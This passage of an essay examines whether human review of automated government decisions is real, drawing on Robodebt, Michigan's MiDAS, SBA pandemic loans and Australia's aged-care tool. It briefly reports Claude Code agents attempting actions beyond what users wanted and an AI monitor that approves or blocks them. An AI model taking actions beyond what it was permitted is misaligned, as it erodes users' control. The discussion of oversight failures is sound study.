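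Rare errors make this worse. In the earlier example, each official reviews 720 cases a month. If one machine-written draft in 100 is wrong, a perfect reviewer finds about seven errors a month, which may be enough to stay suspicious. If the system improves until only one in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer finds an error about every six weeks. The agency still issues 100,000 decisions a month, so 100 people a month would receive a wrong one if nobody caught the errors, but an official who reads carefully finds nothing wrong in almost every hour of work.

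Reviewers therefore look for shortcuts, but the ones they find in machine-written text can mislead them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took an answer to be accurate because it was fluent or merely because it included citations. Asking the system to explain itself may not help, since the explanation can also be wrong and can give the reader unwarranted trust in the answer.

Governments relied on human oversight long before they had AI agents, and the results were disappointing. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies asked, and that the requirement could make flawed systems seem legitimate. Many of the algorithms at issue produced a score or a recommendation, such as a prediction that a defendant would commit another crime, which a judge could at least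 compare with the facts of the case.

An AI agent gives the reviewer far more to check. Before it drafts anything, it makes a plan, searches for documents, calls other software and passes on intermediate results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it does this faster than a person can follow, and that even a simple question, such as why it changed its plan, can be practically impossible to answer. Experienced software developers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the automatic tests. An official could similarly assume that an agent's search was thorough because the list of documents looks complete.

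### How reviewers lose the skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that operators get less practice as machines take over more of their work, yet still have to step in when something unusual happens. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people oversee AI agents.

A Nevada appeals referee with twenty years of experience could probably spot a wrong citation in a machine's draft for some time after they stopped writing rulings, but a new referee who has only ever approved drafts may never learn to. The agency would therefore lose this skill slowly, as experienced staff retired, and if it tested its reviewers in the first year, it could get a good result that no longer held in the tenth.

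The evidence for this decline is suggestive but thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues report about agents comes from software developers, including their own accounts of boredom and lost attention. They also cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but these findings do not show that an official will miss an error in a benefit claim. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, warns that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Few participants in these controlled studies have a professional reputation at stake or years of experience with the same kind of case.

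Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This is convincing for a long software project in which every step is new, but less so for a benefits office, where the same kind of draft arrives every day. Staff there could learn the usual mistakes, provided the agency did not replace the underlying model every few months.

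Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the systems themselves worse, though they have not measured this in a deployed system. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training will favour short and confident output, which is even easier to approve without thought. A government could create the same problem without training anything, by paying a supplier according to the share of drafts that officials accept unchanged.

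### How approval habits change with experience

Some of the best figures on approval come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its original default setting, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

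Experienced users let AI agents act without approval more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which new users let the agent proceed without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for beginners.

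Experienced users seem to exchange one kind of control for another, watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than simply ceasing to pay attention. But some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals, because a user who has switched off approval requests can no longer say no when asked and has to interrupt instead. The figures do not show whether experienced users catch more or fewer mistakes in total.

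In public administration, replacing sign-off with the power to stop the system matters even if people pay as much attention as before. A developer who turns off approval can only stop the system, perhaps too late. Developers can often tolerate this because they keep earlier versions of their code and soon notice when a program breaks. They learn from these failures how far to trust the agent. An official who lets a wrongful refusal through may never learn of it, since the claimant may give up, and the official's trust in the system will grow whether or not the system deserves it.

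### When reviewers do catch errors

Reviewers sometimes do the job well. To test an automatic check, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. In each, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so at least some people were reading the requests. Sales cites research in which doctors who used AI to assess heart scans were more accurate and more confident. Nevada's agency tested its drafting tool on old appeals and found that it gave wrong citations and missed documents.

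In these examples, the reviewers had information that did not come from the machine. The employee knew what they had asked for, the doctor could look at the scan, and Nevada had finished cases to compare with the drafts. They also had a reason to look for mistakes. An official who receives a summary of an unfamiliar case, with a hundred more waiting, has neither advantage.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record of disagreements. This takes time, however, and they note early evidence that people may like systems less when the systems discourage over-reliance. Staff might therefore prefer an arrangement that weakens their review, and tell their managers that the new software is working well.

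Nominal approval is avoidable, but it becomes likely when an agency gives the reviewer little time, no independent view of the case and a lot of extra work for disagreeing. An agency under pressure to finish more cases will tend to create these conditions, because each of them makes review faster.

### Why a nominal check is hard to defend

A manager who examines the records of such an agency will find many thousands of approvals and hardly any refusals. The drafts may be very good, or officials may not be reading them. Either way, the review changes almost nothing, and the manager can propose dropping it. Officials who want to keep it would need examples of errors they had caught, but they will have few if they have not been reading the files.

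Cheap formalities can last a long time. The US government paid a secretary $1,500 a year to sign all 135,000 land patents, or about one cent each, so nobody had much to gain by abolishing the post. Nominal approval costs more today. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spends only one minute on a case costs the agency a dollar, twice as much as the machine's preparation. The agency would spend two thirds of its case-processing budget on a check that almost never changed a decision.

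Anthropic has already replaced a check of this kind. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each reviewed a set of requests that included one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic calculated that its "auto mode", in which another AI model decides whether risky actions may go ahead, would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. From 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans. Willison, a software developer, agrees that this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent evidence that it resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

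The result depends on the kind of human review the machine is compared with. In Anthropic's earlier tests on the 52 real cases, auto mode let 17 percent of the unwanted actions through. The company wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression", and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A government that ran the same comparison would probably test the machine against reviewers under their current workload, even if they had only a minute per case. The machine could win easily, and the agency could then cite its own hurried reviews as the reason to abolish human review. The test would also measure only the errors caught, and not officials' ability to refuse to carry out an unlawful policy, which the government would lose if it abolished the review.

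## Removing reviewers to save time and money

Governments started taking officials out of routine decisions long before AI agents existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch student grants and traffic fines passed from officials who dealt with people directly to officials who worked through a screen, and finally to computer systems that handled the routine cases alone.

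### Student grants and speeding fines in the Netherlands

Officials at the State Student Grants Department once had great freedom to decide who deserved a grant and how much to give. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided he could pay for his own education.

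The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Printing decisions required templates, and templates work only if staff have already sorted the cases into categories, so automating each step forced the department to standardise the one before it. The grant scheme was also expanding and bringing in more applicants. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice, according to Bovens and Zouridis, they "merely pressed a button".

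These officials' approval had already become nominal when a new Student Finance Act abolished it in 1986. The Act laid down the assessment in detail and left them nothing to do. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer made the decision and printed it, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. The Netherlands had gone from approving drafts to hearing appeals without trying exception review or audits.

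Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, traffic offences fell under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a driver who still refused to pay went before a judge. In 1990, the government moved these offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system. Cameras photographed the number plates, and a new collection agency's computers sent out the fines without anyone looking at the case. Under the new law, a driver could no longer get a fine reduced by proving to a prosecutor that a road sign had been missing. The government didn't need a computer that could assess drivers' excuses, because the law no longer took them into account.

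Bovens and Zouridis expect this kind of change mainly in large, centralised agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. The change also requires a coalition of legal experts and system designers, supported by managers who want efficiency. A law that only lists the interests an official must weigh is much harder to turn into a decision tree, but that obstacle has shrunk since 2002. PlanAssist already drafts initial assessments of planning applications, which can involve judgments no decision tree could make, such as whether a house extension would dominate the street.

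The change did some good by legal standards. Software does not take into account what an official might happen to notice, such as an applicant arriving by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies that found much better legal quality when expert systems fully supported the decisions. But discretion moved to the people who wrote the software, who had to decide what vague terms meant. The designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student in the same position, not just the files handled by one official.

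### Robodebt

Australia removed a human check on welfare debts in 2015, with far worse results. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, a compliance officer checked the file for relevant information. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

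The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the department devised a cheaper method, which the Minister for Social Services put forward as a budget measure. The plan covered more than 850,000 possible overpayments and was supposed to collect over A$1 billion, according to the legal magazine LSJ. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 42 years to review them all. The department therefore removed people from the review process, aiming to carry out as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*.

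Robodebt relied on income averaging. An Australian's benefit for a given fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a longer period. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The department then demanded repayment of money the person had been entitled to. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information to support the result.

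Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports. People who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. The Royal Commission into the scheme later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

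Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that when some people appealed, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department kept using it. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful the same year. The government settled a class action at the end of 2020. After the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, a minister said the government had created thousands of permanent public-service jobs to put "the 'human' back into human services".

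Removing the reviewers explains the size of the failure but not all of it, because an officer ordered to apply averaging would have produced the same unlawful debts. With 20,000 reviews a year, even a bad method would have reached far fewer people before the tribunals rejected it, and officers who looked at the files might have noticed that the debts made no sense.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan automated its search for benefit fraud after the 2008 recession, when unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3 percent. The state cut $3 billion in spending between 2009 and 2011, and its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). According to the state's auditor general, the agency had gone more than three years without collecting any fraud penalties and had possibly missed overpayments worth millions of dollars. The agency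 hired private firms to build a system to check eligibility and catch fraud. Its designers intended the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS identified 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the system often accused people without all the information it needed because of a fault in importing data. Some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars. Estimates of how many people the system wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 to 40,000.

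The best-known error rate, 93 percent, comes from the state's first review, which covered only some of the cases, so it is wrong to apply it to everything MiDAS decided, as some headlines did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports a lower rate from a later review of about 28,000 cases. By May 2017, officials had confirmed 52.5 percent of the cases they had read that year but still reversed 47.5 percent. The state auditor found that judges upheld fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but people who appeal tend to have better cases than people who do not.

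The work that MiDAS was supposed to save came back in other forms. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Many other people could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. Officials then had to go through tens of thousands of old cases by hand, roughly the work reviewers would have done before the state took people's money.

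In autumn 2015, about two years after MiDAS started, the agency said that employees would begin double-checking the system's new findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People already accused waited longer for human review. The agency expected to finish reviewing their cases in July 2017, so someone accused in October 2013 might have waited nearly four years for an official to read the file. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid compensation in 2022. It also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, far more than the original system had cost.

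### Why tax assessments cause less trouble

Tax offices assess simple returns by computer with little controversy, although the calculation resembles Robodebt's. An employer reports the year's wages, and a formula gives the tax due. Annual tax depends on annual income, so the reported figure is the one the law requires, but Robodebt used a similar figure to decide what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. MiDAS went further by treating a discrepancy in the records as grounds for an accusation of fraud, although an innocent mistake can produce the same discrepancy.

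A taxpayer can also check the result against a payslip and object. But many people whom MiDAS accused never received proper notice, and a Robodebt recipient might have to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Dutch drivers could appeal to a prosecutor, but few did, perhaps because the fines were correct or because contesting one was not worth the trouble. A camera does at least measure what the driver is accused of.

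If-then rules are therefore not enough to make automation safe. The agency also needs the right data, and the person affected needs a realistic way to correct it. All three systems followed such rules, so an official choosing what to automate could easily have put Robodebt in the same category as income tax.

### What waiting costs claimants

Slow review also does harm, though it rarely leads to a royal commission. *AI in Government*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, says that about 30,000 Americans die every year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. Many would have died anyway, but those with valid claims spent their last months without money they were owed. In Australia, about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

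Whether review is worth the wait depends partly on how long the benefit lasts. Suppose that review delays 100 valid claims by a month each, for a total of 100 months of waiting, and prevents one wrongful refusal. If the benefit is a pension paid for ten years, review saves one person from losing 120 months of income, which slightly outweighs the delay. If it is an unemployment benefit paid for six months, review prevents the loss of only six months of income for the same total delay. This comparison understates the value of review a little, because delayed payments are often made later as arrears, while refused payments are not. Still, the case for faster decisions is strong when benefits are short-term and errors are few.

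An agency can sometimes speed up decisions and still keep sign-off. Schneier and Sanders propose that AI do a preliminary review of the documents in disability cases, which would leave the decision to an official.

The argument from delay also doesn't justify Robodebt or MiDAS, because people weren't waiting for debt notices or accusations of fraud. When an agency automates the approval of claims, claimants share the benefit of its speed, and mistakes usually cost the government money. Automating penalties gets the government its money sooner, but the public bears the mistakes. The two projects may look equally efficient in a budget, or the penalties may look better because they bring in revenue.

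### Too few people to review

Some agencies remove reviewers because they cannot find or afford enough of them. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) reports that US state and local governments had twice as many vacancies as hires in November 2023, and that applications for government jobs halved between 2021 and 2022. Idaho's head of human resources said she was looking for ways to provide services with fewer staff, especially to enroll people in benefits.

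Automation under these conditions can make the shortage worse. Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews for medical and food benefits with online forms and a call centre. The centre's inexperienced staff could not cope with the complicated calls or the millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 percent, according to Shorey, who draws on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left, so the state had fewer people who knew how to decide a case properly.

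In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop to review AI was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Rojas would let agents run without a person only if the agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer that separates internal systems from the outside. He wants each agent to have a minimal role and minimal access. The department would monitor the agents and networks continuously under "zero-trust" principles, which require every user and program to be verified before getting access. He also called for regulation and said he "kind of"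 disagreed with giving AI companies free rein.

These are sensible precautions for a security lead, and most of Rojas's remarks fit IT work better than decisions about the public. But the USDA also lends to farmers and funds food assistance, and an agent with minimal access on a closely monitored network can still misread a farmer's application and wrongly refuse it. If the department extended his reasoning to such decisions, it would need different safeguards, such as audits of refused cases, and these would also require staff.

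Other officials at the conference were more cautious. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, and said whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences. Speakers from the National Institutes of Health and the Library of Congress stressed governance without saying a person must approve each action. The federal government evidently has no settled view, and an agency's choice may depend on how many staff it has lost.

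### Australia's aged-care tool

In Australia's newest dispute, the reviewers remain but are not allowed to change the result. Since November 2025, the Support at Home programme has paid for care that helps older people stay in their homes. A trained assessor questions the applicant, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority. HelloCare (2025) reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the tool is a set of rules and not artificial intelligence.

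Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the Integrated Assessment Tool's results. By the end of October, a new manual limited overrides to a few situations, such as short-term care and moves into residential care. It told assessors not to use overrides to change someone's ongoing level of home support, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The law does not allow this either. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

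At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the official who formally makes the decision serves. A department official replied that this person confirms that the assessors have filled in the tool properly and that the answers describe the applicant accurately. Assessors can also write notes, which help with the support plan but do not affect the funding. The official can therefore reject wrong inputs but has no authority to refuse a wrong result. Without that authority, even a careful reading of the file is not examined approval under the definition used so far.

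The department has a serious argument for the change. Under the old system, people with similar needs got very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages were approved at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 percent. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in need, but some probably came from assessors. An override would bring back some of the inconsistency. Standardisation also helps a government control its spending, and the department complained that people had sometimes received more funding than they needed.

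Speed played a smaller part than in the other cases. The assessor still has to spend up to three hours with the applicant, so forbidding a change at the end does little to shorten the queue.

Little evidence supported removing the official's judgment. The consultants Taylor Fry, who examined data from a trial of 22,002 assessments in 2023, noted that a person might still make the final funding decision and called this an important consideration in their review. Their remit did not cover whether the tool was good enough to do without that person. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, no studies establish how well these integrated assessments predict the services that people go on to need.

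Complaints followed, and the provider association Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). In mid-2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, but the House of Representatives rejected it, according to Aged Care Insite. The minister, Sam Rae, then promised some form of human oversight for contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The department also began letting assessors reopen and amend assessments, which experts quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called a "workaround". An assessor who can change the answers but not the result may be tempted to adjust the answers until the result looks right, which would spoil the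 data the department needs to improve the tool.

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when an outcome was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But the investigation did not test the tool's clinical accuracy or establish how often it was wrong. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called for an override in an interim report in late November. The government has so far offered only a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms later that year. Assessors are still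 not allowed to override the level of home support.

### Does 99 percent agreement make a reviewer unnecessary?

Reviewers may accept 99 percent of a system's recommendations because the system is accurate, or because overwork or automation bias causes them to miss its errors. A manager who wants to remove the reviewers can cite the 99 percent figure in either case.

Suppose that reviewers never change a correct draft. Then

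agreement rate = 1 − (e × c)

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong and c is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewers catch. Agreement is 99 percent whenever e × c equals 1 percent, and many combinations do. For an agency with 100,000 cases a month:

| Wrong drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Drafts changed | Wrong decisions issued | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
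| 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 99% |

If reviewers sometimes change correct drafts, the system may even be perfect, and all 1,000 changes may be the reviewers' mistakes. In that case, removing the reviewers would improve the decisions.

Michigan had no reviewers checking MiDAS's fraud findings, but suppose it had employed some who accepted 99 percent of them. If 47.5 percent of the findings were wrong, those reviewers would have caught only about one error in 48. A manager who relied on the agreement rate would have dismissed the reviewers and kept the system.

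In the extreme case of the Australian tool, officials are not allowed to change the level of home support, so they agree with the algorithm in every case they approve, whether or not it is right. The department could not tell the Senate how often officials had challenged a result. It reported about 800 requests for internal review. It had completed 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason, so this figure is not the tool's error rate either.

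Even when 99 percent agreement does mean the system is accurate, reviewers may be worth their cost. In the earlier example, ten minutes of review for each of 100,000 cases cost $1 million a month. If reviewers correct 1,000 errors, each correction costs $1,000. That is too much for a parking permit, but worth paying to prevent a false accusation of fraud with a $20,000 fine. If 20,000 drafts are wrong and careful reviewers could catch them all, each correction would cost only $50. An agency with a poor system and inattentive reviewers would therefore gain the most from better review, yet it can cite the same agreement rate as an excuse to end review.

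An agency can find out which situation it is in by taking 300 approved cases at random and having other officials decide them from the file, without seeing the draft or the earlier approval. If 19,000 wrong decisions had gone out, the sample would contain nearly 60 of them. If the officials find none, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. For discretionary decisions, the agency would have to allow for lawful differences of opinion, perhaps by asking two officials to decide each case. At ten minutes a file, one reading of the sample takes 50 hours and costs $3,000, while the check that the agency is considering abolishing costs $1 million a month.

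## Emergencies and whether suspended checks return

An agency can take months to decide whether to drop reviewers to save money, but in an emergency it may have only hours. There can also be good reason to skip review in an emergency, because people suffer while they wait for an official to finish reading.

### When skipping review looks justified

Suppose that a government is about to approve an emergency measure and a proper review takes 24 hours. The review has a 1 percent chance of stopping an error that would cost $1 billion, so on average it is worth $10 million. Skipping it looks justified when

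cost of delay per hour × hours of review > chance that review stops the error × cost of the error

If a 24-hour review provides about $10 million in benefits, it should stay in place when each hour of delay costs $10,000, because the total cost is $240,000. At $1 million an hour, the total is $24 million and the review should be suspended. The costs and benefits are equal at about $417,000 an hour, so the review should return once the crisis eases and delay costs less than that.

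Officials have to guess both the value of the review and the cost of the delay, usually under pressure. If the review had a 3 percent chance of stopping a billion-dollar error, it would be worth $30 million, and officials should keep it even if the delay cost $1 million an hour. Nobody has seen enough billion-dollar errors to tell whether the chance is 1 percent or 3 percent. Officials will probably give too much weight to the cost of delay, which is much easier to notice because the people waiting call to complain.

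They may also compare a full review only with no review and overlook a shorter one. A four-hour review that caught half as many errors would cost $4 million at the higher rate and be worth $5 million. The chance of an error can also rise once people learn that nobody is checking, as happened with American disaster loans in 2020.

### The two-person rule for US disaster loans

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to firms after hurricanes and other disasters. Before the pandemic it received about 65,000 applications a year and normally required at least two employees to approve a loan, a practice it called the "Rule of Two". On 31 March 2020 alone, it received more than 680,000 applications, according to its inspector general's report, *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020).

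SBA dropped the two-person rule. A subcontractor's software checked each application, and those without major warnings went in batches of 25 to 50 to an SBA team lead, who approved them "with little to no vetting". An SBA official told the inspectors that the software counted as the first reviewer and the team lead as the second. Loan officers handled other applications one at a time, with a target of at least four an hour.

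Congressional investigators later found that the team leads could not have vetted the batches, because the system did not let them open the files. SBA had itself requested the batch function, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022). As many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million approved applications may have had no human review, and a batch could include applications with up to two signs of possible fraud. The report comes from the staff of a Democratic-led committee and blames the Trump administration, but the inspector general had already described the batches in similar terms. SBA was formally at step 3 of the six steps, with officials approving cases in bulk, but it had effectively reached step 4 because people looked only at the cases the software flagged.

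Reviewing those 1.6 million applications at four an hour would have taken 400,000 hours. SBA's disaster office had about 3,700 employees and contractors in late April, so the work would have taken nearly three weeks if all of them had reviewed applications full-time. That is a long wait for a restaurant with no customers, but the average loan took 49 days to arrive anyway, and the office had more than 9,000 people by the end of July. SBA could probably have given each file a short review by making applicants wait moderately longer.

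Fraudsters took advantage of the weaker checks. One applicant submitted 38 applications, which the software flagged as possible fraud or duplicates. Different loan officers handled some of them, and at least two were approved and paid, for a total of $384,600. SBA OIG found $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address with another borrower. SBA's managers disputed the findings, partly because applicants can share an address for innocent reasons, such as when an accountant applies for several clients.

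Estimates of the total fraud differ widely. SBA OIG's *Report 23-09* (2023) estimates that potentially fraudulent payments made up over $200 billion, or at least 17 percent, of the money paid out through the disaster loans and the larger Paycheck Protection Program. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) estimates $36 billion across four programmes, counting only cases that still looked fraudulent after further review. Neither figure isolates the effect of dropping the second reviewer, because SBA also stopped checking tax records and relaxed other controls.

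Some human review came back before the pandemic ended. On 10 August 2020, the inspector general briefed the head of SBA on the suspicious loans. The same day, SBA cut back batch approval and told staff to resolve every warning before deciding. By then it had approved more than three million loans. In 2021, under a new administration, SBA began checking applicants against tax transcripts and the Treasury's "Do Not Pay" list. SBA says 86 percent of the likely fraud dates from the first nine months of the pandemic.

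It is less clear whether the two-person rule returned. SBA's list of the controls it added to the disaster loans in 2021 does not include a second person's approval of every loan. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a later process in which software screened each application and people reviewed the files with anomalies. For newer disaster loans, SBA OIG (2024) found that software checks every application for links to suspected pandemic fraud. These checks led SBA to decline 5,625 applications, but it approved another 188 despite the flags. Human review therefore returned mainly for applications that software had flagged.

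### Universal Credit in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced a similar rush of claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It received 2.4 million new claims between 1 March and 26 May 2020, peaking at over 100,000 a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2019-20*. To pay people on time, DWP relaxed about 200 controls and moved 6,000 of its 8,000 counter-fraud and compliance staff to processing claims. Claimants no longer had to attend an interview in person.

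The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022) gives DWP's estimate that it overpaid 26.6 percent of the money spent on claims from March to June 2020, compared with 10.9 percent for earlier claims. Part of the difference may be because the surge brought in more people whose circumstances carried a higher risk of fraud or error. DWP put the cost of the relaxed controls at £1.3 billion up to March 2021. Spread over the 2.4 million claims of that spring, this comes to about £540 each, and less if later claims are included. Many governments would pay that to avoid leaving families without rent money for weeks.

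The justification weakened quickly, however. By the summer of 2020, new claims had fallen to less than twice their normal daily number. But in April 2022, DWP had not fully reversed 25 of the relaxations and had made another 31 permanent. It had assessed the fraud risk of each one subjectively at the start and never updated its assessment. In terms of the delay-cost rule, nobody had repeated the calculation after delay became less harmful.

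A permanent relaxation is not always a mistake, because in some cases the crisis may have shown that a check was not worth the effort. Claimants with a health condition used to bring or post a doctor's note, and now they keep it and show it if DWP asks. Online training for job advisers also began as an emergency measure, but DWP tested it properly before keeping it.

Most of the 200 controls did return, but rebuilding the workforce behind them took longer. A new fraud investigator needs security clearance and training that can last over a year. The backlog of investigations grew from 5,000 to 23,000 between March 2021 and April 2022. DWP also reviewed more than a million claims that it had accepted under the relaxed rules and was still paying, and found fraud or error in 12 percent.

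In 2022, DWP began a larger programme to recheck existing claims. It grew from seven staff to 3,100 by April 2024, and a contractor later supplied about 2,600 more, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell to 9.7 percent in 2024–25, close to the 9.4 percent of 2019–20. Across all benefits, the rate was 3.3 percent, still above the 2.4 percent from before the pandemic.

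DWP restored its checks largely because going without them was expensive. The government set aside £6.7 billion over nine years for work on fraud and error, on the understanding that this work would reduce benefit spending.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up only some of them. The officials and firms that benefit defend the rest, court rulings from the crisis become precedents, and the public gets used to the change. The government enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. One example is the withholding of income tax from wages, which the United States introduced in 1943 to help pay for the war and still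 uses.

Many emergency powers do lapse. The United States ended most of its wartime price controls in 1946. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war. Most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act 2020 expired two years later. These cases do not refute Higgs, who claimed only that governments retreat partway, but almost any leftover power would support that claim. It is more useful to ask how many suspended checks return and how soon. For Universal Credit, about seven in ten of the relaxed controls had returned within two years.

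Higgs's reasoning also gives some grounds to doubt that reviewers will disappear, because if agencies cling to staff and powers, they should want their reviewers back. Both SBA and DWP came out of the pandemic with more people looking for fraud than before. SBA's anti-fraud review team grew from two full-time employees to 280, and DWP gained thousands of staff and sought new powers to get information from banks.

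But in both cases the missing checks had cost the government money. A finance ministry has less reason to restore a check that protects citizens from the government, and Australia kept Robodebt going through years of complaints. Both agencies also had experienced staff left when they tightened their checks. If AI had already replaced those staff, the agencies would have had to recruit and train new people first.

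### Does slow adoption lead to a later rush?
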